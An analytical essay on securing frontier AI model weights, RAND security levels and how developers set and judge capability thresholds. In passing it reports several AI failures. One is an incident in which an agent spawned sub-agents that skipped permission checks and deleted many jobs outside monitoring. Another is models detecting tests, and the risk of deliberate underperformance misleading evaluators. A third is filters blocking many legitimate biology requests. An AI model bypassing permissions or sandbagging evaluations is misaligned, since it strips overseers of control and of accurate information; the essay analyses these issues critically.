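| Access to weights | Temporary, with a stated reason, a hardware key and a colleague's approval | Two people, at least one from the highest vetting grade |
| Software | Only approved programs on staff computers | Only tested and signed code in weight enclaves |
| Network | Audited cloud systems | No outside connection, and a hardware cap on data leaving each enclave |
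| Buildings | Searches for bugs and intruders, and simulated break-ins | Shielded zones modelled on intelligence facilities |
| AI chips | No specific measure | Memory isolation, encrypted connections and tamper protection |

A company could introduce most of the measures in the middle column through new software, rules and hiring, but those in the right-hand column require different buildings and chips.

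The similar numbering of ASL-3 and SL3 is misleading, because a company can meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insider threats. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders as well as criminal groups. In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic amended its policy to exclude all sophisticated insiders from the scope of the security standard, a revision it called minor. Until then, it had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The policy's description of a sophisticated insider covers people who can request access to systems that process the weights, which could include many employees.

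### Why a threshold can trigger too late

The first version of the SL5 Standard covers only requirements with long lead times. A company can tighten its login rules in weeks, but it can't quickly build a shielded data centre or a vetted workforce. Security features also have to be in a chip's design before production begins, so a developer that asks for them once the chip is on sale has to wait for a later generation.

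Thiergart and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that companies had to start then for SL5 to be possible by 2028 or 2029. That gives a lead time of about 22 months to the start of 2028, or 45 months to the end of 2029. RAND estimated in 2024 that some of the missing measures might take five years, which is more consistent with the later date.

Suppose instead that a company waits for a test result before starting work, and a model crosses the threshold in January 2027. With the same lead time, SL5 protection would arrive between November 2028 and October 2030. Until then, a capable state could try to steal the weights. A company that took the if-then rule literally would have to stop development for two to four years, which few would do while their competitors carried on.

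Even an early start may be too late. Thiergart and colleagues cite a January 2026 remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI might be one or two years from building its own successor without human help. If he was right, AI will reach that point between January 2027 and January 2028, and the fastest project begun in March 2026 would finish just as that range ends. If he was too optimistic, a company that built early will have spent a great deal on facilities it doesn't yet need.

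The task force's answer is for companies to build the facilities, chips and vetting systems in advance, so that they could move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. A capability threshold could sensibly govern that last step if tests could show six months ahead that a model would reach it, but even this is demanding. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from around spring 2026, cites a British government assessment that AI capabilities on benchmark tasks were doubling at least every four months. At that pace, they would grow almost threefold in six months and 64-fold in two years.

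OpenAI's framework partly addresses this. Its requirements for "Critical" models apply when a model reaches the threshold or when the company forecasts that one will. A forecast a few months ahead could trigger the activation of controls, but the decision to build them has to rest on a view of where AI will be in several years, which tests of current models can't provide.

Work on the early steps has begun. MATS, a research training programme that hosts members of the SL5 team, reports that the team is prototyping mock SL5 data centres in coordination with frontier developers.

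### A national effort and its costs

Sella Nevo, who led RAND's work on the levels, thinks companies will not do this alone and gives two reasons in the 2025 essay *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*. A company bears only a fraction of the harm if someone steals or corrupts its model, and it falls behind its competitors if it invests heavily in security and they do not.

Nevo proposes that the White House coordinate a two-to-three-year programme across defence, intelligence, energy and science agencies. It would pay for research on secure chips and software, help companies screen staff, and share threat intelligence. Every quarter, the National Security Agency, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems with the methods a hostile state would use, including unknown software flaws and physical break-ins.

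The largest part of the plan concerns buildings. Nevo wrote that no existing facility could both make full use of a frontier model and defend it against a top-priority state operation. Agencies would first study whether they could convert existing sites. They would then build small pilot facilities that can run models but not train them from scratch, followed by full-scale data centres at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own them and run them with industry partners, much as it does the Energy Department's national laboratories.

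The pilots would also serve as emergency sites for models that turn out, after training, to be critical to protect. This would partly address the lead-time problem, since a company surprised by a test result would have somewhere to put the weights. The company could run the model there but could not train a successor, so it would still have to pause training or continue it elsewhere with weaker protection.

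Nevo argues that creating the option of SL5 does not in itself slow AI progress, because nobody has to use the tools until the need arises. This is fair, though preparation does take engineers and money away from other work. Most of the burden on research comes when a company starts using the stricter controls.

That burden is substantial. Lisa Thiergart, who leads the SL5 Task Force, described it in a May 2025 talk, before the draft existed. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, argued that American security clearances take too long for the AI industry and that the strict division of information common in secret programmes would reduce productivity prohibitively. Many of the industry's technical staff are not US citizens, and companies cannot simply replace them. Few leading engineers would agree to move to a remote data centre. She wanted the industry to reuse government methods where they fit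 and invent new ones elsewhere.

The draft reflects these worries. It allows remote offices on the isolated network, uses private vetting in place of government clearances, and keeps most experiments outside the enclaves. Each concession also helps a capable attacker. More offices mean more buildings to defend, and private vetting is weaker than the government's. The draft leaves open whether anyone can secure a long-distance link against a state.

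*Closing the AI Security Gap* suggests limiting the burden by applying the strictest security to fewer models. Companies would list the models they use internally, identify those more dangerous than anything they sell, and protect at least those against standard state operations (corresponding to SL4). Candidates include models without safety training and models that can reach the company's own training systems. Companies would also ask staff what working conditions they could accept, since the paper reasons that plans that ignore the burden on staff lead to inaction. This looks more achievable than moving a whole company to SL5, and it would give developers experience of stricter controls. It would do little to limit the burden if every researcher used the most dangerous model all day.

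### The levels companies have reached

No developer has published an independent assessment that places it on RAND's scale, so the available figures are estimates. In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were much further behind. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that companies do not publish this information. She works closely with their security teams, so she is well placed to judge, but outsiders cannot check how she reached her estimate.

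The plans companies had published by then were not much more ambitious. Nevo noted that Google DeepMind planned only SL2, a level not designed to stop crime syndicates or insiders, for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. Google DeepMind's strictest recommendation, for models that could largely take over AI research, was roughly SL4. Nevo found no concrete security commitments in OpenAI's framework, even for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. The framework listed general security aims but did not specify which attackers they should stop. OpenAI had not yet defined the security it would require at its highest threshold.

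A year after Thiergart's talk, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3, with some SL4 controls. Its main evidence for the SL4 controls was Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report, which described a list of approved programs and limits on outgoing data. Anthropic enforced those limits in its network, whereas SL4 requires them in hardware. An intruder who took over the network's management software might be able to lift the network limits but not hardware ones.

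Anthropic gave a fuller account in its second Risk Report, published on 14 August 2026 and covering events up to mid-July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review, summarises the appendix on weights. Anthropic aims its ASL-3 protection at cybercriminals, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not at sophisticated insiders or states that can chain together previously unknown software flaws. It states that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. Its admission about itself is strong evidence because it had reason to claim more. Its statement about competitors is weaker evidence because they reveal little about their defences.

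Anthropic also expects protecting model weights to become harder. It keeps adding computing sites, and their security varies. Models improve faster than defences do, which helps attackers. As Anthropic makes it harder to misuse its models through customer accounts or to copy their abilities from their answers, stealing the weights becomes relatively more attractive.

The appendix lists ten controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, hardware security keys and caps on outgoing data. The caps were not in the October 2024 plan, so Anthropic has gone beyond that plan in at least one respect. But the public version redacts caveats on six of the ten controls without identifying which six. Anthropic has a good reason to hide weaknesses from attackers, but readers cannot tell whether the caps, for example, apply everywhere or have large exceptions.

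Incidents also provide evidence. In April 2026, Anthropic learned that contractors at outside firms had obtained a key that let them use several models, including the powerful, restricted Mythos Preview. They did not gain access to the weights, so the case is better evidence about access control than about the risk of theft. Another incident is more relevant to insider threats. Anthropic was not logging one employee's AI use, and that employee set an AI agent to work on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents, which skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted many jobs. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, staff found out through the deletion because monitoring did not cover the agents. Anthropic has since added controls that would probably have blocked the agents, but its monitoring still does not cover all use of sensitive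 clusters.

Outside reviewers could check some of what the public cannot. Since 29 April 2026, Anthropic's policy has allowed its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's directors, to request an external review of a Risk Report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026) that the Trust had not requested one for the August report.

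## How a developer decides that a threshold has been crossed

Strong protection for a model's weights takes years and a great deal of money to build, so the decision that a model needs it has large consequences. Developers describe, in a sentence or two, an ability they would consider dangerous, then collect evidence about whether a model has it. The descriptions are fairly similar across companies. Collecting the evidence is harder than writing the descriptions, and the evidence has become less clear-cut as models have improved. Anthropic's case is especially well documented because the company has published its testing rules since 2023 and changed them repeatedly.

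### The thresholds in words

The Anthropic entries in this table paraphrase the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. The OpenAI entries follow its April 2025 framework, and the Google DeepMind entries follow its September 2025 wording, which predates its 2026 revision.

| Area | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons, help for novices | Significantly helps people with basic technical training make or obtain, and use, chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe | High: meaningfully helps novices create known biological or chemical threats | Helps actors with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale (CBRN) |
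| Weapons, help for experts | Can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop novel weapons | Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or completes the whole process without people | No separate threshold |
| Cyberattack | No threshold in this policy | High: removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. Critical: finds and exploits zero-days in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plans and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets | Helps with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
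| AI research | Can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in pace | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a skilled mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: fully automated AI research | Substantially speeds up AI progress, or can replace any Google team working on AI at similar cost |

These definitions leave many terms vague, and Anthropic's footnotes clarify some of them. For the novel-weapons threshold, the team using the model might have millions of dollars and members with recent PhDs from leading programmes. The scarce experts number in the hundreds worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. Anthropic's reports on individual models call its two weapons thresholds CB-1 and CB-2. Neither covers radiological or nuclear weapons, which Anthropic's 2025 policy had included.

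Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on the baseline used to measure its help. OpenAI compares a model's help with the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic suggests comparing the novel-weapons case with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline keeps the threshold from rising as AI improves. If developers compared each model with its latest rivals, each might add only a little danger while the total kept growing.

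The companies differ most on hacking. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate but set no threshold, partly because the same skills help defenders. The current policy has no threshold either, although Anthropic sorts models into cyber tiers. In November 2026 it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable released model, fell short of the second tier, which covers models that can run attacks entirely on their own, develop new methods and adapt to stay inside a network. Zvi Mowshowitz considers it odd to leave cyber risks out of the main threat models. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra supports his view, since a hacking threshold led OpenAI to hold back work on an unreleased model.

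### From a sentence to a test

To find out whether a model helps novices build a biological weapon, testers use proxies, which are safer tasks that require some of the same skills. For its Mythos Preview model, Anthropic listed automated tests, probing by experts, and uplift trials among its tests for chemical and biological risk. In an uplift trial, some participants work with the model and others without it, and the difference in their results measures what the model adds.

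Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 show how far a proxy can be from the threshold. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes results from an exercise in which participants had 16 hours to work on one of two scenarios, one about bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria) and the other about rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the submissions without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they could not have finished in time without Mythos 5.2. But no submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how novel a minor variation was.

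Anthropic concluded that the model had not reached CB-2. Mowshowitz agreed, but asked how much higher the numbers would have had to be to change the company's mind. The exercise produces several numbers, but the threshold is defined in words, in terms of replacing world-leading specialists. Unless the company says in advance which results would count as crossing it, someone has to judge afterwards whether the results are close enough.

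Hacking is easier to score, because a piece of software either has a given flaw or doesn't. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes an Anthropic test built on 1,829 published vulnerabilities. Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6 percent of them, compared with 81.3 percent for Opus 5.5 with its safeguards switched off. These scores are somewhat less informative than their precision suggests, because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack and published flaws may have appeared in a model's training data. A score near 90 percent also leaves little room to measure further improvement.

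A low score can mean that the model lacks an ability or that the testers failed at elicitation, which means getting the model's best performance. Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic had to assume that users might jailbreak the model and that thieves might steal its weights. It therefore tested versions without safety training, because that training could hide abilities that these attackers could use. Testers also had to consider what a realistic attacker could gain from expert prompting, further training, or software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks.

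Models that recognise tests make elicitation harder. Help Net Security reports that Mythos 5.2 and its more restricted counterpart, Fable 5.2, more often expressed suspicion that they were being tested than other recent Claude models did. Anthropic told customers that this makes the models' behaviour in real use harder to predict. Testers would misjudge a model's intentions if it behaved well because it detected a test. Deliberate underperformance is a more serious problem for a capability threshold because it would lead testers to underestimate the model's abilities.

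Testers also need to leave a safety margin, because a model's abilities continue to grow after the test. The developer may train it further, and users discover better ways of prompting it. Anthropic's 2025 policy also accounted for the possibility that someone would steal the model in the following months and improve the copy until it crossed a threshold.

### From fixed tests to an argued case

In its first policy, in 2023, Anthropic tried to turn this margin into a formula. It measured progress in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in method. If a model performs as well as the old methods would have with four times the computing power, its effective compute has grown fourfold. Anthropic promised to run specified tests after every fourfold increase and at least every three months, and to use 1 percent of the training compute on elicitation.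 It would design the tests to give a warning while a model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the threshold.

A model that just avoided triggering the warning would have one-sixth of the threshold's effective compute. By the next test, its effective compute could have grown fourfold, to two-thirds of the threshold. So in theory a model could not cross the threshold between tests.

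In practice, nobody knew how to set a warning threshold six times below a danger level that no model had yet reached. Anthropic disclosed in its review of the first year that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish this buffer, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. Some tests also lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or picking the best of several attempts, and one round of testing finished three days late. Anthropic judged that these lapses had not made its models meaningfully less safe. That is plausible for the models of 2024, but the buffer and the elicitation techniques were both meant to prevent a false sense of safety.

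The October 2024 version dropped the sixfold buffer and the 1 percent rule. It kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the testing interval from three months to six, because the shorter interval had pushed staff to prioritize frequent testing over good testing. The longer interval is reasonable if models improve slowly, but with faster progress, a model can change more between tests.

In place of the fixed tests, Anthropic now had to argue that a model was safely below each threshold. Version 2.2 set out four parts of that argument:

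- a map of the most likely ways someone could cause harm with the model
- tests giving strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- a demonstration that serious attempts at elicitation had failed to bring them out
- an informal forecast of how much the results might improve before the next round

Anthropic could rule out both of its AI research thresholds without testing for them directly if a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the final decision.

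Most importantly, if Anthropic could not make the case that a model was below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. According to a footnote, this might last for a substantial period in which the company could not rule out the risk, even though the model was not demonstrably close to the threshold.

Version 3, which took effect in February 2026, moved further from fixed rules. Anthropic wrote that it could not give highly specific details in advance about which evaluations it would use to decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. It replaced the fourfold trigger with a Risk Report every three to six months and a separate analysis whenever it releases a significantly more capable model. If Anthropic finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment (pursuing goals its developers did not intend) or automated research, the analysis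 is due within 30 days.

The burden of proof has also changed for the automated AI research threshold. In 2025, unresolved doubt about whether a model had crossed the threshold counted as a crossing. Under Anthropic's current wording, a model meets the threshold only "if we determine" that it satisfies one of the two conditions. Anthropic must still publish its reasoning, but it is no longer required to act cautiously when unsure, though it still may.

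### What doubled progress means

One of those two conditions is a doubling in the pace of AI progress, which Anthropic illustrates with a numerical example. If developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and better methods get three times as much out of each unit, effective compute grows ninefold (3 × 3). Doubling the pace means making two normal years' progress in one, so effective compute would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

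More generally, at *r* times the normal pace, a ninefold annual increase becomes an increase of 9 to the power of *r*. Growth is 27-fold at 1.5 times the normal pace and 729-fold at 3 times. Small differences in the estimated pace therefore lead to large differences in the models expected a year later.

Doubling researchers' productivity would not double the overall pace of progress. Even if it doubled the rate at which methods improve, computing power would still only triple, because faster programmers do not make chip factories produce more. Methods would improve 9-fold instead of 3-fold, for a total of 27-fold, which is one and a half times the normal pace. To reach 81-fold, or twice the normal pace, methods would have to improve 27-fold in a year, which normally takes three years. Real gains would probably be smaller, because researchers need computing power to run experiments, and a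 faster researcher may just wait longer for results.

Anthropic's wording in version 3.0 could be taken to mean either progress in AI abilities or the productivity of researchers, and the company clarified in April 2026 that it meant the former. The difference matters because productivity figures can look dramatic. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, reasoned that this does not mean eight times as much research, since coding is only part of the job. Assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, Kwa estimated that coding agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with this analysis. Even if it is right, doubling a researcher's output falls well short of the threshold.

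### Claude Opus 4 and Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic first relied on the rule about doubt to decide a case in May 2025. Its threshold at the time, CBRN-3, was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In one uplift trial, participants spent up to two days drafting a plan to acquire a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 without its safeguards scored 63 percent, about 2.5 times as much. Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, raised scores by a factor of about 1.7.

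People with a good plan on paper can still fail to make a weapon in the laboratory. Anthropic applied the ASL-3 safeguards to Opus 4 because it could no longer clearly rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, though it had not concluded that it had. It left Sonnet 4 at the lower level. The trial was therefore good enough to separate the two models, but neither it nor the later randomised trial settled whether the stronger one was dangerous.

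In February 2026, Anthropic had to decide whether Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed its AI research threshold, which was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. The model had done so well on most of the automated tests that they no longer helped to rule this out. As METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) discusses, the decision rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff members, who were asked whether the model could entirely replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on surrounding tools. None thought so, and Anthropic determined that Opus 4.6 was below the threshold.

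Anthropic acknowledged that ruling out the threshold now required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The survey had an advantage over an artificial test because the respondents knew the work and had used the model. But there were only 16 of them, they worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer, and they were predicting what the model could do with better tools.

Other research gives reason to distrust such impressions. In a survey by METR (2026), technical workers reported that AI had made them three times as fast at the median, but had made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. Controlled experiments can also mislead. In early 2025, experienced software developers took 19 percent longer on tasks when they could use AI. When METR (2026) repeated the experiment with later tools, returning participants took an estimated 18 percent less time and new ones 4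 percent less, but both uncertainty ranges included no effect. The tasks and developers likely to gain the most were often missing from the later sample, so the true speedup could be much higher.

METR also reviewed the wider argument about automated research in Anthropic's February Risk Report. It had unusually good access, including five passages withheld from the public, a draft of Anthropic's internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) still found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. This suggests that the withheld material was not the only reason the argument looked weak to the public, though the conclusion could still be correct.

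Anthropic hedged its decision on Opus 4.6 by publishing a report on the model's risk of sabotage. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised such a report for every future model that was clearly more capable. Crossing the threshold would have required ASL-3 security, which was already in place, and an argument that the company had dealt with the risks of a model pursuing the wrong goals. The sabotage report addressed many of the same risks. The evidence on the threshold was thin, but a wrong decision would have made less difference than that suggests.

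### How the thresholds changed in 2026

Anthropic rewrote two of its thresholds before publishing its August 2026 Risk Report. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (April 2026), the threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" groups such as expert-backed teams with moderate resources. Since late May, a model has to functionally replace the scarce experts to meet the threshold. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* drew attention to the effect of this change. The August report accepted that Anthropic's models might give relevant attackers significant help, but concluded that they did not meet the new threshold.

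Anthropic appears to have moved the threshold after its models had reached it, but the change made the threshold harder to reach in some ways and easier in others. The April version required potential damage "far beyond" COVID-19, while the new one includes weapons with comparable effects. A model that gave significant help might therefore have been below the old threshold too, if the help was with less destructive weapons. Anthropic says it made the change because the new wording tracks the threat better. thezvi accepts that a model replacing experts is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about ignoring other routes, such as a model that makes many existing experts somewhat more effective.

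Anthropic changed its threshold for AI research in July. Under the April wording, it compared the observed pace of progress with the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. Now the observed pace must also be twice the fastest pace Anthropic saw over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. If progress would have slowed to half its earlier pace without AI, and AI tools restored that pace, this would count as a doubling under the April wording but not under the July wording.

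Anthropic argues that the threshold should catch the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that a steady trend may well stay steady. This is coherent, since Anthropic is concerned with runaway growth. But in this example, AI would account for half of the company's progress without crossing the threshold. A company that depended so heavily on its models would have other reasons to worry, such as whether it could still check their work.

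The August report presents a doubled pace as a possible early warning. Anthropic most fears a compounding process that multiplies effective compute by between a thousand and ten billion within a year. If normal growth is ninefold a year, as in the example, that would be about 3 to 10.5 years of progress in one year. One test for OpenAI's Critical threshold, a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, falls in the same range.

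Anthropic introduced a test called CoBench for the other condition, replacing its researchers. The test measures how often a model can find the underlying cause of problems that the company's staff had already solved. Anthropic thinks a model that scored 85 percent could fully substitute for its research staff. An internal system called Model 2 scored 62.8 percent, Mythos Preview 54.8 percent and Mythos 5 50.3 percent. The stated pass mark is a great strength of the test. But Anthropic had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, which should have lowered that model's score, and it still scored higher than Mythos 5, which Anthropic introduced in June as the most capable model it had trained. One such score is not enough to rank models, let alone to show that a model can replace the research staff.

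The August report concluded that AI had made Anthropic's research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reported signs that the models' ability to carry out research was accelerating. Within three months, the estimates were close to the threshold.

When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, it estimated that progress was running at 1.88 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.62 to 2.28. In the ninefold example, growth would be about 62-fold a year, with a range from 35-fold to 150-fold. In 32 of 100 recalculations of the trend, the pace at least doubled. METR had just estimated a speedup of about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three times, for a different, more advanced internal model. Anthropic nevertheless wrote that it did not believe use of Mythos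 5.2 was doubling its progress.

thezvi objected that a company with those figures could not rule out a doubling. Under the 2025 rule this would have been decisive, because an unresolved doubt counted as a crossing. Under the current one, Anthropic could treat an estimate just below two as an answer. A day after the release, however, it updated the document it had filed to sell shares to the public and stated that it had met the threshold. The policy covers a doubling that the company either observes or expects, and Anthropic based the finding on future models and its overall rate of progress. The same document warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened.

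### Whether the measurements are good enough

Critics can make a strong case from this history. The most convenient tests stop detecting improvement just as models become dangerous. Developers are then left with expert opinion, much of it from their own staff. The thresholds change as models approach them, and a company with billions of dollars at stake decides what the evidence means. thezvi describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then going by feel, although he thinks the decisions are usually good.

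Defenders reply that a developer only has to act when it cannot show that a model is below a threshold, and doesn't need to know whether the model has crossed it. Opus 4 is the best evidence for this, because uncertainty was a reason to act in that case. A company that tested badly or too little would, in principle, have ended up with more safeguards.

This reply works well for the novice weapons threshold but less well for higher ones. Once Anthropic had applied ASL-3 to Opus 4, continued doubt about later models required few new measures. In June 2026, Anthropic simply treated Mythos 5 as having CB-1 abilities, but it then had to decide about CB-2, for which its recommendations are far more demanding. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 was below CB-2, "with some uncertainty", and deployed the public version, Fable 5.1, with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. If every uncertainty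 counted as a crossing, Anthropic might have had to treat Mythos 5.1 as having crossed CB-2.

Acting on doubt also requires a feasible response. A developer that has prepared its safeguards can be cautious, but one that would need years to build them has a strong incentive to conclude that the threshold is still far off, or to rewrite it. And as tests get weaker, a rule of acting on doubt would eventually place every new model above every threshold and require maximum protection for all of them.

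The objection limits what a threshold can do without better tests, but it does not defeat the scheme. Developers could strengthen the reply by stating in advance which results would fail to rule out a crossing, as Anthropic partly did with the 85 percent mark on CoBench. Outside testers also help. The UK AI Security Institute, Frontier Design and METR tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release. They have less to gain from a favourable result, though they depend on the developer for access and often have little time.

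### What each kind of error costs

A false alarm imposes strict safeguards on a model that does not need them, and some of the burden falls on legitimate users. Anthropic's filters on Fable 5.2 block most biology research tasks and pass them to an older model. After an update in November, the filters blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests and 60 percent fewer cybersecurity requests, and Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers them just as robust. If so, a large share of the earlier blocks had inconvenienced people without making anyone safer. False alarms about security can do more harm, because they slow researchers down, and a pause in training lets competitors move ahead. Repeated false alarms would also make staff and the public less likely to take the next warning seriously.

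If a developer fails to detect that a model has crossed a threshold, a dangerous model is left with weak protection. The developer can tighten safeguards on use later, although it cannot undo harm that has already happened. If a capable thief takes the weights in the meantime, the developer cannot get them back, even if a later test detects the capability. Missing the threshold for automated AI research carries another risk, since the developer might discover the acceleration only when its models had already moved well beyond what its safeguards could handle.

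A developer can calculate how probable it must be that a model is over the threshold to justify acting. Let *p* be that probability, *F* the loss from a false alarm and *M* the loss from a miss. The expected loss is (1 − *p*) × *F* from acting and *p* × *M* from waiting, so acting is better when *p* is greater than *F* / (*F* + *M*). This cutoff is 1 percent if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and 20 percent if it is four times as bad.

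Nobody can put reliable numbers on *F* and *M*, but the formula shows why different safeguards need different standards of proof. A filter on biology questions is a small burden compared with an epidemic, so a small unresolved risk is reason enough to use it. Stopping a company's research for two years while it builds a shielded data centre is a much larger burden, and a developer could reasonably ask for stronger evidence first. Preparing early lowers *F*, so the developer can act on weaker evidence and the tests don't have to be as accurate.

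## Which security level each capability is given, and why

After deciding that a model has crossed a threshold, a developer still has to decide how well to guard the weights. Google DeepMind recommends a level on RAND's scale for each capability. Anthropic names a rough level for the whole industry and has a separate, less demanding plan for itself. OpenAI lists kinds of controls without specifying which attackers they should stop. No framework includes a method for calculating the level from how dangerous a model is. Some developers explain their choices, but their reasons don't always support the level they picked.

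### The published matches

The Google DeepMind entries in this table come from the April 2026 version of its framework. The Anthropic entries come from version 3.1 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect the same month. Anthropic has since reworded its thresholds for novel weapons and AI research. The OpenAI entries come from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dated April 2025, and those for Microsoft, Meta and xAI use the wording that METR quoted in December 2025.

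| Developer | Capability or risk tier | Security for the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Help with CBRN weapons, cyberattack or manipulation | SL2+ |
| Google DeepMind | AI progress substantially faster than in the past | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Automating the work of any Google team that improves AI | SL4, which the whole field must adopt |
| Anthropic | Help for novices with known types of chemical or biological weapons | Own plan: ASL-3. Industry: precautions against opportunistic theft |
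| Anthropic | Help with novel chemical or biological weapons | Own plan: at least ASL-3. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automated or dramatically faster AI research | Own plan: research into much stronger security, and logs of all critical AI development. Industry: roughly SL4 |
| OpenAI | High | Six groups of controls, such as access management and layered defences |
| OpenAI | Critical | Additional controls during development, which the framework leaves open |
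| Microsoft | High | Protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders |
| Microsoft | Critical | Its strongest safeguards, probably including tamper-resistant workstations and physical limits on outgoing data |
| Meta | High | Access for a core research team, and protection against hacking |
| Meta | Critical | Access for a few experts, and protection as far as "technically feasible and commercially practicable" |
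| xAI | No separate tiers | Protection against a motivated non-state attacker |

Google DeepMind created SL2+ by adding measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers to RAND's SL2. These may include a team dedicated to insider risk, background checks for staff with sensitive access, and round-the-clock searches for intruders. According to METR, the September 2025 version recommended plain SL2 for the same three capabilities, so the company has raised its recommendation. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, counts this change among the main improvements in the new version.

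It is hard to tell how far SL2+ falls short of SL3, because SL2+ addresses insiders and well-resourced criminals, the same attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. But at SL3, Google DeepMind would add controls that prevent one person from getting access alone, and would further protect against copying the weights out. SL2+ therefore reduces the risk from insiders but may not stop a single employee from reaching the weights. The company also adopts RAND's goals but not its lists of measures, so even a model at Google DeepMind's SL3 might lack RAND's caps on how many people have access.

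In April 2026 Google DeepMind also introduced lower thresholds, called Tracked Capability Levels, for models that could cause significant but not severe harm. These have no numbered security level. For a model with enough stealth and awareness of its situation to undermine human control, for example, the company only has to judge that its security is adequate.

Other companies are less specific. G42's second level should make it highly unlikely that a malicious organisation, even a state-sponsored one, gets the weights. Its third and fourth levels are both meant to resist concerted attempts with state support, so the wording barely distinguishes them. Amazon promises security measures at its critical thresholds and points to practices it already follows, such as encryption and hardware security keys. Meta's phrase "commercially practicable" allows cost to limit protection for its most dangerous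 models.

*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the framework's 2025 version, pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond to capabilities at the highest level, Critical. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level, but Astra reached it first. On 18 August 2026 OpenAI still described the revision as future work, and on 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that the model had reached the Critical threshold.

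OpenAI therefore had to work out the security for its first Critical model while it was developing that model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra High for biological and chemical weapons and below High for AI self-improvement, so hacking was the only category that called for the stricter treatment. OpenAI encrypted the saved copies of Astra, tightened access to them and isolated risky work from the internet. These measures are sensible, but OpenAI did not state whether they would stop a criminal group or a state. It described two dangers, malicious use and unauthorised actions by the model, and did not discuss theft of the weights separately.

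Developers can thus treat the same kind of ability very differently. OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to a model with advanced hacking skills, while Google DeepMind recommends the lowest security level in its framework for a model that greatly helps with cyberattacks. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI's Critical threshold is probably higher than Google DeepMind's cyber threshold. But Google DeepMind has only one cyber threshold, so it recommends no stronger security for models with greater cyber abilities.

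### Who would steal the model, and why

Much of the reasoning depends on whether the people who would benefit most from a model could steal it. Google DeepMind argues that a model that helps with CBRN weapons would mostly help attackers with low to medium resources. Such groups are unlikely to mount a theft at RAND's OC3 level, the class that includes crime syndicates. The company therefore considers SL2+ enough, even though a leak could be highly damaging.

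Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required ASL-3, which protects against theft by non-state attackers, for models that could help people with a basic technical background make weapons. Anthropic expected to need ASL-4, which would protect against theft by states, for models that could substantially help the weapons programmes of moderately resourced states.

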